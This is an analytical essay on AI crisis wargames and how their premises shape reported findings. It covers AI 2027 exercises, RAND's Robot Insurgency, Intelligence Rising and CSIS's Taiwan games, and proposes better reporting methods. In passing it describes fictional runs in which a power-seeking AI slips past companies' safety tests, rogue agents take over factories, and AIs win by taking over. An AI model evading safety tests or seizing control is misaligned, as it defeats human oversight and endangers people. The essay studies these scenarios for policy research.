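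These events are better evidence about the scenario than about the exercise built on it, because a player who runs the leading company can choose to pause. They make it harder to defend a facilitator who rules that no company would ever pause. But they don't test the scenario's hardest decision, which OpenBrain's leaders face when AI already does their research and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A company gives up much less by pausing before that point. A government that refuses to slow AI down in 2026 might also change its mind after seeing what the officials in the story see.

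Inference Magazine's reviewer objected most strongly to those officials being "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The review called this "extremely unrealistic" because great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence, including an advantage of their own that frightens the other side. The exercise could help test this objection if people with experience of nuclear policy played the officials without having read how they behave in the story.

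### Starting from a review of the evidence

RAND Europe instead based its exercises for senior European officials on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks by an international group of experts. It developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Shamir and colleagues describe a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model whose developer the government funds and publicly backs. Criminals use the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

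The crisis depended on AI that helps criminals attack computer systems, a government that has invested in the company responsible, and a rival that releases its model openly. The officials did not have to accept a takeoff speed or a date for superintelligence, so someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both take such a crisis seriously. A sceptic can also check the claims about AI-enabled cyberattacks against the evidence in the safety report.

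The attacks were in the script, so the likelihood ratio for the crisis itself is still 1. Some of the lessons also follow closely from the script. For example, participants wanted governments to be able to evaluate AI models independently after playing a crisis in which the government had no trustworthy way to do so and had to rely on the developer's assessment.

The officials' behaviour was less predictable. They debated whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine operational problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They were also reluctant to act against a company the state had promoted, since this meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. The script created that conflict of interest, but the officials had to decide how much it would hold them back. Players in a game set in *AI 2027* could face the same decision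 about how a president should treat OpenBrain, though they might already know what the president in the story decided.

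## Has changing a premise reversed the result?

Changing a premise and replaying the game is one way to test how much the premise matters, but few people have done this with AI crisis games. The clearest case is a pair of AI Futures runs described by someone who played in both. The humans won the first run easily, and the AIs won the second just as easily.

### A worried America and a worried China

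In the first run, the American administration was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won because the pause worked.

In the second run, called Optimal China, the Chinese government was the worried and competent actor instead. It wanted to prevent both American dominance of AI and a catastrophe that ended humanity. The people playing AI companies, safety researchers and Europe behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won. This was the run in which a power-seeking AI slipped past the American companies' safety tests.

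The participant attributed the difference to leverage. America had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could keep racing and probably win, accepting some risk of an AI takeover. Without a deal, China would lose the race, so it gained from almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When the worried American administration proposed a treaty, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing America to support it. In Optimal China, the Chinese government could lead on safety, put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, and still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't mind the risk.

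A simple bargaining model helps to show which premise mattered most. Suppose control of the whole future is worth 100 points, and America expects to win the race unless AI takes over. If its leaders put the risk of a takeover at r, racing is worth 100 × (1 − r) points to them. Suppose also that a pause removes the risk and that the treaty gives America a share s of the future. America then gains from signing only if

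s > 1 − r

American leaders who put the risk at 5% would demand more than 95% of the future, which leaves China less than 5%. If China insists on at least 30%, no treaty can satisfy both. But if American leaders put the risk at 60%, they gain from any treaty that gives them more than 40%, which leaves room for China's 30%.

China's own estimate of the risk isn't in the formula, but it could still matter, because a sufficiently frightened Chinese government might settle for 4% to stop the race. Optimal China made that harder, because under its premises China also had to treat American dominance as unacceptable. The two runs therefore differed in more than which country was worried, since the worried country was stronger and already set on leading a pause in one, but weaker and with a further demand in the other. Going by the model, the result depended more on how worried the Americans were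 than on anything about China.

### How much the premises had settled

The pause in the first run was almost a premise itself. The scenario resembled the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan rather than predicting it. If a game has a capable American government determined to pause, and a China that gains from almost any deal, a pause is the likely result. The players still had to negotiate it, and China's failure to win over Brazil may have emerged from play, but the human victory was much closer to being stipulated.

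The blogger Friedman makes a similar objection to the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political transformation the policy needs. He also notes that the plan's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year. A game that stops a year after the signing would therefore miss most of the ten-year risk, and players could easily win with a treaty that had about an even chance of failing later.

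China also had little time, because the run began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo agreed that China's position was difficult but thought its players could have been bolder, above all by pressing harder for a deal early on. If he is right, the AIs won partly because of those players' choices.

Events during the run also show that America's advantage was not entirely fixed. Non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. A month of Taiwan's chip production was then larger relative to the computing power that remained, so Taiwan mattered more. With more time left, this might have given China something to bargain with.

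Chance also played a part, because the AI's goals were drawn at random. The participant's account doesn't include those goals for the worried-America run. If that AI was well aligned, the humans might have won without a pause. But if the pause stopped development before the AI became dangerous, its goals may have made no difference.

The failure to pause may have hurt the humans both by leaving them less time and by letting one company's AIs outnumber everyone else's. AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up about a fifth of all AIs at the start of Optimal China, and at one point a little over half. AIs used by the general public did little to change the outcome, but one participant thought they could have changed it if there had been a pause.

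With only one run of each version, the reversal may well be a coincidence. If the changed premise made no difference and humans and AIs had an even chance of winning each run, a human win followed by an AI win would still happen 25% of the time. If the change instead cut humans' chance of winning from 90% to 10%, that sequence would happen 81% of the time. Someone who considered these two explanations equally likely beforehand should now give the second about a 76% chance. The argument about leverage is better evidence than the two results because it gives a reason to expect the same outcome with other players.

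### Changing the attacker in the middle of a session

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players first advise the president without knowing who attacked, then advise again after learning that autonomous AI agents did. The same people play both versions, so a change in their advice can't come from a change of players. Smith and colleagues describe what changed over the four runs, which began in spring 2025.

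Advice about China changed most. In the first turn, participants said an attack by China would be an act of war calling for an assertive response, while an attack by terrorists or a rogue AI would call for working with China. Cooperation was one option among several, and they couldn't safely choose it until they knew who was responsible. Once they learned about the AI agents, participants in all four runs called international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted the two governments to have a back channel in place before any crisis.

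Participants also began looking for ways to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted to know what the AI was trying to do and whether anyone could communicate with it. In two runs they discussed the public, and their concern shifted from preventing panic to deciding what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

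Other advice made sense whoever the attacker was, and participants called these measures "no-regret" options. Before they knew who was responsible, they already wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All of these measures still made sense when the attacker turned out to be an AI.

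The four groups were very different. One had 12 people, nine of them junior analysts, and another had 11, all current or former officials. Both came to see cooperation with China as vital, so that advice didn't come from only one kind of participant.

But the second turn changed more than the attacker's identity. A week had passed, and the agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Participants may have wanted China's help because the crisis was now global. If so, they might have given the same advice about a computer worm released by terrorists. Every group also received the information in the same order. RAND plans further runs in which participants may be able to trace the attack quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. Those runs could show whether either capability changes the advice, but the current format can't show whether the advice would work.

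Nobody appears to have published a pair of AI crisis games that differ only in takeoff speed or only in the odds of misalignment. RAND's Two Moonshots runs don't provide this comparison, because participants brought their own beliefs about takeoff to the same script. We have to look outside AI for a series of games in which designers changed premises one after another and counted the results.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

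The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published such a series in January 2023. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) report 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They based the combat rules on military history and weapons data and kept them the same in every run. They played three runs with the assumptions they thought most likely, then changed some of those assumptions to favour one side or the other.

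| Assumptions | Result | Average length | Average area of Taiwan held by China | Average US combat aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (3 runs) | Two decisive Chinese defeats; one stalemate leaning against China | 14 days | 2,600 km² | 270 |
| Favourable to China (18 runs) | Three decisive Chinese defeats; otherwise mostly stalemates | 21 days | 6,240 km² | 484 |
| Favourable to Taiwan and its allies (1 run) | Decisive Chinese defeat | 7 days | Under 780 km² | 200 |
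| Taiwan fights alone (1 run) | Chinese victory | 70 days | All of it, about 36,000 km² | None |
| Japan neutral (1 run) | Chinese victory | Just over three weeks | Not reported | Not reported |

The run counts in the table come from the list of all 24 runs. Elsewhere in the text, Cancian and colleagues count 19 runs favourable to China and two favourable to Taiwan, which would bring the total to 26. Their breakdown of the runs favourable to China also covers only 15 of the 19: three defeats, seven stalemates leaning against China, three leaning towards it and two that could have gone either way. The averages are therefore approximate, but they clearly show that China didn't win any of these runs.

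Two changes did reverse the result. In one run, America and every other country stayed out, and China advanced slowly up the island, reaching the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks. This run also had premises that the others didn't share, including an ammunition shortage that made Taiwanese forces fire half as often after two months.

In the other run, Japan stayed neutral and did not let American forces fight from their bases there. The designers created this run, which they called Ragnarok, to find out what China would need to win, because it had kept failing even under assumptions that favoured it. They considered the scenario unlikely. American fighters couldn't take part effectively without the bases, so China could concentrate its missiles on Guam and its aircraft on supporting its troops. America lost four aircraft carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, and 15 submarines.

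Ragnarok also differed from the most likely case in assuming that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile, couldn't hit ships at sea. In four of the listed runs, this was the only change, and China won none of them. Comparing Ragnarok with those four runs, rather than with the most likely case, isolates the effect of Japan's neutrality.

Assuming that the JASSM-ER missile could not hit moving ships made the war harder for America but did not reverse the result. America had thousands of JASSM-ERs but only about 450 LRASMs, a long-range missile built to sink ships, and it used all its LRASMs within the first week. Public information left it unclear whether the JASSM-ER could hit moving ships, so the most likely case gave it a modest ability to do so. When the missile lacked that ability, China's fleet survived longer and more games ended in stalemate.

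An assumption can also matter more when combined with another. Forbidding strikes on mainland China did more harm when the JASSM-ER missile couldn't hit ships at sea, because its best remaining use was striking Chinese ports and air bases. A designer who tested the ban only with missiles that could sink ships would underestimate the harm.

Some changes affected the losses but not who won, since Taiwan remained autonomous with or without them. About 90% of the aircraft that America, Japan and Taiwan lost in the most likely case were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them. Spreading aircraft across large civilian airports in Japan therefore saved many of them, and so did keeping American carriers and bombers out of range at the start. Better American pilots and fighters made little difference, because little of the fighting was between aircraft in the air.

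In one version, the designers weakened the defences of every ship, which helped America because China had far more ships within range. In the most likely case, each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, and ships fire two at each missile, so 9% of missiles get through (0.3²). With the weaker defences, a quarter of them hit.

Some premises also stayed the same in all 24 runs, so their effect went untested. Taiwan always resisted, and China always chose to invade. Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that American help would be futile if Taiwan surrendered before that help arrived. CSIS's *Lights Out?* covers 26 later games about a blockade instead of an invasion, and finds that a blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain.

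Classified games run for the Pentagon reportedly go much worse for America. Because these games are secret, Cancian and colleagues can only make informed guesses about why. Umpires may rely on personal judgement instead of fixed rules. A game may cover only the first few days, before American reinforcements arrive. It may be designed to expose weaknesses, or it may overstate China's abilities. Any of these could change whether the same war looks winnable. Analysts in CSIS's *Are Washington and Beijing on a Collision Course over Taiwan?* likewise caution that individual results vary significantly with a game's design and purpose.

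### Premises, players and luck

The Taiwan games give some idea of how much the players alone can change the outcome. The three runs of the most likely case had identical premises, but American losses ranged from 168 to 372 aircraft. In one of those runs the Chinese team never attacked the bases in Japan. Under the assumptions favourable to China, America lost between 90 and 774 aircraft, mainly because some American teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan and others held back.

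The highest and lowest losses in the most likely case differed by 204 aircraft, almost as much as the difference of 214 between that case's average and the average under assumptions favourable to China. Someone who played each version only once could easily have mistaken the effect of a cautious team for the effect of a helpful premise.

The winner of the war varied much less. China won both runs in which America fought without access to its bases in Japan, and none of the 22 in which America had access. If the premises made no difference and China was going to win two of the 24 runs anyway, the chance that those two would be the ones without the bases is 1 in 276.

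A single run can also be good evidence that a premise caused a reversal, if other players could not have avoided the steps that led from one to the other. A more careful American team in Ragnarok might have saved many ships by keeping its fleet away from Taiwan, but it would still have had no bases in Japan for its fighters. The outcome of Optimal China depended more on the players' choices. America's lack of concern made a treaty hard to get, but another Chinese team might have found a threat or an offer that worked.

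Kokotajlo said he would like to try again and see whether China could win. If a new team won from the same start, against an AI with the same goals, the earlier loss would seem more likely to be due to the first team's decisions. If several teams lost, the premises would be the more likely cause. The AI's goals should stay the same in each game because a lucky draw of goals could otherwise let the humans win regardless of how China's team played.

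## Which reported findings were written into the rules?

Readers can sometimes tell from a single game how much a premise mattered. If the designers describe their rules, readers can check each finding against them to see whether the players could have done anything else. Intelligence Rising has the fullest published record for this, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recurred over 43 runs alongside the relevant game mechanics.

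Those patterns have reached a wide audience. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition in AI. The project can't validate that alarm if its rules rewarded runaway competition.

### How the facilitators reached their findings

The 43 runs took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play. The three facilitators, who had also helped create the game, wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri.

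Forms exist for 17 of the runs. On them, facilitators described the game and ranked eleven themes by prominence, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Several of these themes reappear among the twelve patterns. They may have been common in the games, but people asked about espionage after a game are also more likely to remember it.

Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then separately listed answers to three questions, one of which was about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. Together, the three facilitators sorted their answers into groups and named the groups. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the runs, but for many of the others they had only their memories, some nearly four years old. The paper gives few counts and mostly uses words such as "often" and "usually". These words may not match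 how often things happened, since a missile strike in the last ten minutes is easier to remember than a quiet treaty.

### Twelve patterns and three questions

For each pattern, we can ask whether the rules would have allowed the opposite, whether they rewarded the pattern, and whether it could have come from the players' background.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for players, explains most clearly what the rules reward. A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if its budget or its hard, soft or cyber power stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops radically transformative AI without enough safety work. The slides don't mention a shared win for allies. Teams must also assign all their researchers to a project every turn.

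Most players knew something about AI. In at least 10 runs, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. Five runs took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

In the table, "written in" means the rules or the facilitator's rulings produced most of the pattern. "Rewarded" means the rules gave players a reason to act as they did, though they could have acted otherwise. "Emergent" means the rules neither required nor clearly rewarded the pattern. These labels are judgements, because the published accounts leave out many of the game's numbers.

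| Pattern | Relevant mechanics | Could the opposite happen? | Did the rules reward it? | Could players' background supply it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberattacks are common | Cyber power; hacking tools on the technology tree; secret actions | Yes | Yes; theft brings research, and a cyber lead can win | Partly | Rewarded |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI together | Victory conditions; research progress; safety roll | Yes, if one team keeps its breakthrough secret | Yes, for each team that tries | Partly | Partly written in |
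| Companies race and leave safety until late | Research capacity; victory conditions; safety roll | Yes | Yes | Unlikely; many players knew the risks | Rewarded |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions; power scores | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rewarded |
| Blocs form along national lines | Two governments and their companies as teams | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes | Emergent |
| Taiwan comes up but isn't decisive | Hard power; computing power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly written in |
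| Cooperation is hard | Optional defection check; extra checks on American nationalisation | Yes | Yes; no shared win | Unlikely | Partly written in |
| Governments react late and stability falls | Problems caused by new AI; stability score | Yes, if governments act early | No, but each team has only two actions a turn | Partly | Written in, except the failure to act early |
| American elections disrupt long-term plans | Election roll every two turns | Yes, with luck or continuity | No | Yes | Partly written in |
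| The US government and companies argue over autonomous weapons | Weapons on the technology tree | Yes; companies sometimes refused | Partly | Yes | Topic written in; bargains emergent |
| Teams build up resources | Research capacity | Hardly | Yes | Not needed | Rewarded |
| Chip shortages slow AI but don't stop it | Free-form actions that reduce research capacity | Only if the facilitator rules so | No | Partly | Written in by rulings |

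### Governments that fall behind

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tell policymakers that states will always be catching up with the last generation of AI unless they regulate its pace or invest in anticipating its effects. They report that in most runs, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. But they write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early.

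New AI products in the game can bring "concerns", the designers' term for harmful side effects that players may be able to reduce. Global stability falls if nobody deals with them. In the paper's example, it starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of these concerns and partly because of hostile moves between America and China. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero within about three more turns and everyone would lose.

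The designers introduced the limit of two policy actions a turn to make attention scarce, but it also works against governments. Suppose companies create three concerns a turn and a government needs one action to fix each. A government working alone falls one concern further behind every turn, even if it uses both actions on these concerns and none on defence, elections or its rival. Real governments can do more than two things in the two years that a turn usually represents.

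The rules allowed governments to regulate AI effectively, so it counts as a finding that players rarely did. Government teams struggled to think of effective regulation, and some players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued radically transformative AI. In some runs, governments took strong action on safety early, then moved on to other goals. No rule required this shift, although the limit on actions meant that continuing to work on safety left fewer actions for other goals.

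The paper also gives evidence from outside the game. Deaths from car accidents began to level off only after about a century of regulation, and social media went unregulated for more than a decade. These cases are better evidence that governments lag than the 43 runs of the game are, because the game was designed to make governments lag.

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which reflects research on how to govern advanced AI. If it gives government players policies to choose from, they may act sooner because they no longer have to invent everything themselves. Its effect might have shown how much of the problem was a shortage of ideas, but that effect is unreported because the analysis leaves out every run with the policy tree. This exclusion keeps the 43 analyzed runs comparable with one another. Fifteen of them took place in 2023 or later, so the facilitators may have had runs under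 both sets of rules from the same period to compare.

### Several teams at the finish

Joint finishes are common in Intelligence Rising. If they also happened in reality, stopping the leading company wouldn't be enough. In the paper's example, several companies work on the final system after somebody makes the underlying breakthrough public. The breakthrough sometimes came from one of the teams and sometimes from the facilitator, who introduced it as an independent discovery.

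According to the slides, a die succeeds on a five or six. Suppose two companies each roll four dice for the final system and one success is enough. Each company then succeeds about 80% of the time. Both succeed in 64% of runs, only one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%. If one company had kept the breakthrough to itself, the other couldn't have rolled, so the facilitator makes a second winner likely by making the breakthrough public.

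An independent discovery can be realistic, since many real companies do AI research and the game has only a few teams. In one online run, all the players agreed to stop most research into new AI abilities, and the facilitator then explained that companies nobody was playing would continue theirs. The paper doesn't report how many runs had a breakthrough that came from the facilitator. In those runs the joint finish was nearly built into the game, while in the others it depended more on which teams had published or stolen research.

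The time limit also encourages several companies to try to win at the end. The slides list four to six rounds of about half an hour each, so players can tell when the last one is near. In that round, a company that has held back for safety has no later turn in which to win.

The players may also have found a shared finish more believable, since they often objected to stories in which one company became rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that these objections could reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, and they point to the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s.

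### Safety left until late

Companies in the game put off safety research and often try to get governments to pay for it. The rules reward safety, because a team can't win with an unsafe system. But under the same rules, a company gains no more from a rival's safe win than from a catastrophe.

Suppose a company can deploy now with a 60% chance that its system is safe. Another turn of safety research would raise that to 90%, but a rival would have a 40% chance of deploying first, with a system that is 60% likely to be safe. The company wins 60% of the time if it deploys now and 54% of the time if it waits (0.6 × 0.9). If it cares only about winning, it deploys now, although waiting would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 22%.

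The decision can change if the company also values a rival's safe win. Waiting lowers its own chance of winning by six percentage points but gives the rival a 24% chance of a safe win (0.4 × 0.6), so the company should wait if it values a rival's safe win at more than a quarter of its own. One player on an American team realised too late that losing to another team was better than everyone losing. The player wanted a version of the game with a cooperative way to win, and said that nothing in the existing rules had encouraged the team's early efforts to cooperate.

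On the last turn the incentive is stronger still, because a team that delays can't win. This may help explain why no team delayed deployment for safety reasons. Some players did pause AI development before anyone reached that point, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such pauses often prevented catastrophes in their games.

The victory conditions can't explain everything. Avin and colleagues described an earlier version of the game, played before the designers formalised those conditions. In almost all runs, players still put all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when they didn't know what it would be worth and earlier advances had proved risky. But that version was competitive too. The designers had made researchers scarce partly because scarcity "generates an adversarial tension" that pushes players to be creative.

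The pattern is also harder to dismiss because the players study AI risk. We'd expect them to be more careful than most people, but they still put safety off. The result is best reported as a conditional finding that even people who know about the risks tend to postpone safety work when a rival's success counts as their own defeat. Real executives may face that incentive too, but we can't tell from the game how strong it is for them.

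### Chinese teams that merged

In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and a Chinese technology company (Tencent or Baidu) start as separate teams. Nobody told the players to merge them, but the two teams spent most of their turns around the same table, planned their actions together and in effect became one actor. American companies also tended to side with their own government, but they acted without its knowledge much more often than the Chinese company did.

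The rules allowed other alliances. Four teams can form two pairs in three ways, and only one of those follows national lines. The two governments could have allied to restrain the companies, for example. Avin and colleagues found that several kinds of alliance could last in earlier runs, including those between governments and between the heads of rival AI laboratories.

Of the twelve patterns, the merging of the Chinese teams is the best candidate for an emergent finding. Merging brought some advantages. The American companies had more research talent, so the Chinese teams had a reason to pool theirs. Facilitators also made it harder to nationalise an American company than a Chinese one. But the slides offer Tencent no victory of its own if China wins, so the rules didn't simply reward the teams for merging.

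The merger may still reflect the players' beliefs about China more than China itself. Of the 43 runs, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, one was in Singapore and eight were fully remote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that many players were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, and warned that a confident portrayal may not be accurate. If British students believe that Tencent does whatever Beijing wants, they will probably play it that way. The facilitators also describe Chinese companies as representing the state's interests, so they had little reason to question the merger.

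Chinese teams also tended to take AI safety seriously. The facilitators write that over the years they have become more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. No rule made the Chinese teams careful, but players who worry about AI may bring that worry to any role. Other players can play China very differently. In one online run, an experienced player asked for the role in order to outmanoeuvre the idealists, then negotiated a safety treaty while secretly building up cyber power.

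That player had planned to build up AI research but switched to hacking in the first round because of the rules. China started with five points of cyber power to America's four, and a three-point lead held for a full turn would win the game. The frequency of espionage in these runs is therefore weak evidence that it would be just as common in a real race, though it may be.

### Attacks, treaties and elections

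In quite a few runs, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI. They argue that a country that is behind may see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty protects its independence. That could well be true, but under these rules a team loses if its rival wins, so it has a reason to attack even without that fear.

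The pattern of broken treaties is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the few runs with an agreement to slow down or share development, at least one party usually defected. But with four parties, this would happen in about half of all treaties even if each party kept its word 84% of the time (0.84⁴ is about 0.5). The result also depends on a rule that one company's defection matters to everyone.

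American elections come every two turns, and the facilitator decides them by rolling dice, taking account of events such as unrest or foreign interference. China has no comparable changes of power built into the rules. If each election had an even chance of changing the party in power, 75% of runs with two elections would have at least one change. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. Although the change of power came from a dice roll, the players chose how the new president behaved. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from portraying one party's president to portraying the other's. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the US, "and that's exactly what we're seeing right now". News about the real administration is better evidence of that sensitivity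 than players' portrayals of an imagined one.

The facilitators' assumptions also affected how much Taiwan mattered. In about a third of the most recent runs, China acted towards the island mainly to get computing power, and invaded to seize its chip factories. American companies then fell behind but kept going. The facilitators had assumed that new chip factories in Arizona would be working by 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote the paper, they expected 2028 and acknowledged that losing Taiwan might do more damage than their games had shown.

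### Why most AI Futures runs end in superintelligence

The same three questions apply to the AI Futures Project's statement that most runs of its exercise end with the development of superintelligence. Some runs evidently end without it, since the statement doesn't cover all of them. But the game follows the pace of *AI 2027*, as Adler notes, so it is heading for superintelligence before players make any choices. The project's description doesn't mention victory conditions, so we can't tell what the rules reward. Players who know the published story may also treat superintelligence as the natural ending.

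The statement therefore describes a result that was mostly written into the rules. The runs that didn't end in superintelligence would be more informative if the project described what happened in them.

The project's other statements also vary in how informative they are. It reports that "there are always cyberattacks", which isn't surprising in a game that opens just after China has stolen an AI. Taiwan is invaded in only some runs, and a few runs escalate to a third world war. Those outcomes depend on something that differs between runs, such as the players' choices, the dice or the facilitator's rulings.

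### The defence that the game is for teaching

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, because they also designed the game. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and new facilitators are recruited through their professional networks. The players have tended to be young, educated and well off. The researchers would like teams in other parts of the world to develop their own games and compare the lessons.

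They also list start-ups among the things the game represents poorly. It concentrates on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although they thought start-ups were producing the most innovative AI. Facilitators can introduce a start-up as a sudden shock, but it has no lasting role in the story. The game therefore can't show whether a new competitor would disrupt the blocs that form around the established companies.

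Their main defence is that Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game. They believe it is still useful for exploring plausible futures, because players can attempt almost anything. CSER lists three purposes for the game: making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, teaching lessons from AI governance research, and studying how players think about such problems.

These rules make sense in a game used for teaching. A teacher who wants students to understand why companies neglect safety should give them a reason to neglect it, just as a flight instructor may switch off an engine in a simulator. But those simulated failures can't be used to estimate how often engines fail. Likewise, if the designers build lessons from the research literature into the game and players act them out, the runs can't count as further evidence for those lessons.

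The defence is weaker for the paper's advice to policymakers, because that advice goes beyond teaching. For example, the paper recommends that governments prepare options for nationalising AI companies at short notice. The facilitators found that nationalisation, especially with international agreements, gave teams the best chance of success. But in the game, a nationalised company stops competing with its own government, and the facilitator decides how well the merged organisation works. Real governments would also want to know whether scientists would resign or research would slow down, which a facilitator can only guess.

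The game's designers deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, so that players would consider the possibility that it might. Several years later they wrote that, to their chagrin, the accelerated pace had proved surprisingly accurate. They learned this by watching real AI systems improve. Running the game could not have shown it, because they had designed AI to advance quickly in every run.

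## How can findings be separated from assumptions?

Readers of Intelligence Rising's results have to infer from the published patterns which rules may have produced them. Designers can spend an afternoon before anyone plays writing down what they have fixed and what they expect to follow from it. With more time and more players, they can also change a premise and measure what happens.

### Writing down the premises

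A useful list pairs each premise with the result the designers expect from it. For the nine-month game in which inspectors need 18 months to set up, the list would include the players' failure to finish an inspection regime, so nobody could later report it as a discovery. If the designers also predict that players will pause AI development in about 30% of runs, and players pause in 70%, the designers have learned something they didn't know when they wrote the rules.

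*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tells five stories about AI and gives the assumptions behind them. The story called Plateau has four: companies run out of good training data, AI agents lose track of long tasks, businesses take years to adopt the technology, and investors stop paying for ever larger data centres. A reader who rejects one of these assumptions knows which parts of the story to discount.

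*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a study based on a wargame about hacking and nuclear weapons, is a good model for separating findings from assumptions. It sets out three rival hypotheses and the pattern of results that would support each. The designers were still surprised that players trusted their own cyberweapon far more than they feared the enemy's, although the game described the two in nearly identical words.

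Designers can also show their list of premises to people who won't play and ask them to predict how the game will end. If 18 out of 20 predict the ending correctly, the players' decisions probably added little to the outcome, even if no single rule forced it.

The method fails when designers don't notice a premise. They may list the takeoff speed and forget that they gave each company a single leader who can't be outvoted. A facilitator who has read the predictions may also nudge players towards them, so it is safer for someone else to keep the list until the game is over.

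### Reporting results with their conditions

After play, designers can report each result in the form "given these premises, this happened in k of n runs". This requires only record-keeping, and it lets readers substitute their own premises.

Suppose a designer sets the odds of misalignment at 80% and runs a game 40 times, and the dice make the AI misaligned in 32 runs. Players pause in ten of those, and the AI takes over in the other 22. If the report gives only the total, 22 takeovers in 40 runs, a reader who puts the odds of misalignment at 20% can't use it. If the report also gives the takeover rate among runs with a misaligned AI, 22 of 32 or 69%, she can replace the designer's odds with her own by multiplying that rate by 0.2, which gives 14%, without running another game. The calculation works only if players would have behaved the same way under her odds, which is likely if they weren't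 told the designer's odds but doubtful if they were.

Counts also stop readers from making too much of things that never happened. If no group in 30 runs signs a treaty, the true rate could still be almost 10%. In the milder of Schneider and colleagues' two crises, none of 115 teams launched a nuclear attack, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames and their data, and PolicyEd calls for more analysis of patterns across games. For AI crisis games, such an archive would need to record each game's clock, odds and main facilitator rulings as well as its ending. Otherwise analysts would be averaging results from games with different premises.

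### Changing one premise

Conditional reporting can't show whether a premise caused a result. To find out, designers have to change the premise and keep everything else the same. Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming specialist at RAND, calls games built for this purpose "alternative conditions" games. Comparable groups face the same decision under two or more sets of conditions, and the analyst compares what they decide and why. The finding is the difference between the groups, so no single run has to be a good forecast.

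The sponsor's question has to be narrow enough for such a comparison. Bartels explains in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. "How might an AI crisis unfold?" is a broad question. Two sets of groups could answer a more focused one, such as "Do governments agree to inspections sooner if superintelligence is nine months away than if it is 36 months away?" The designers would give both sets the same roles, opening scene and rulings, and change only the date. Each set would need different people, because a group that plays twice remembers the first game.

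Running a series of games doesn't automatically separate findings from assumptions. War on the Rocks describes offices that run several games on one problem from different perspectives and expect each game to benefit from the one before. This may well improve the later games, but if the designers revise the scenario, rules and participants between runs, they can't tell which revision changed the result.

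The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose a premise raises the share of groups that pause from 10% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, designers need about 62 runs with the premise and 62 without it, or 124 in all. The AI Futures Project has reported a little over 30 runs of its exercise. If the premise raised the share from 10% to 70%, about ten runs under each condition would be enough, so small studies can reliably detect only large effects.

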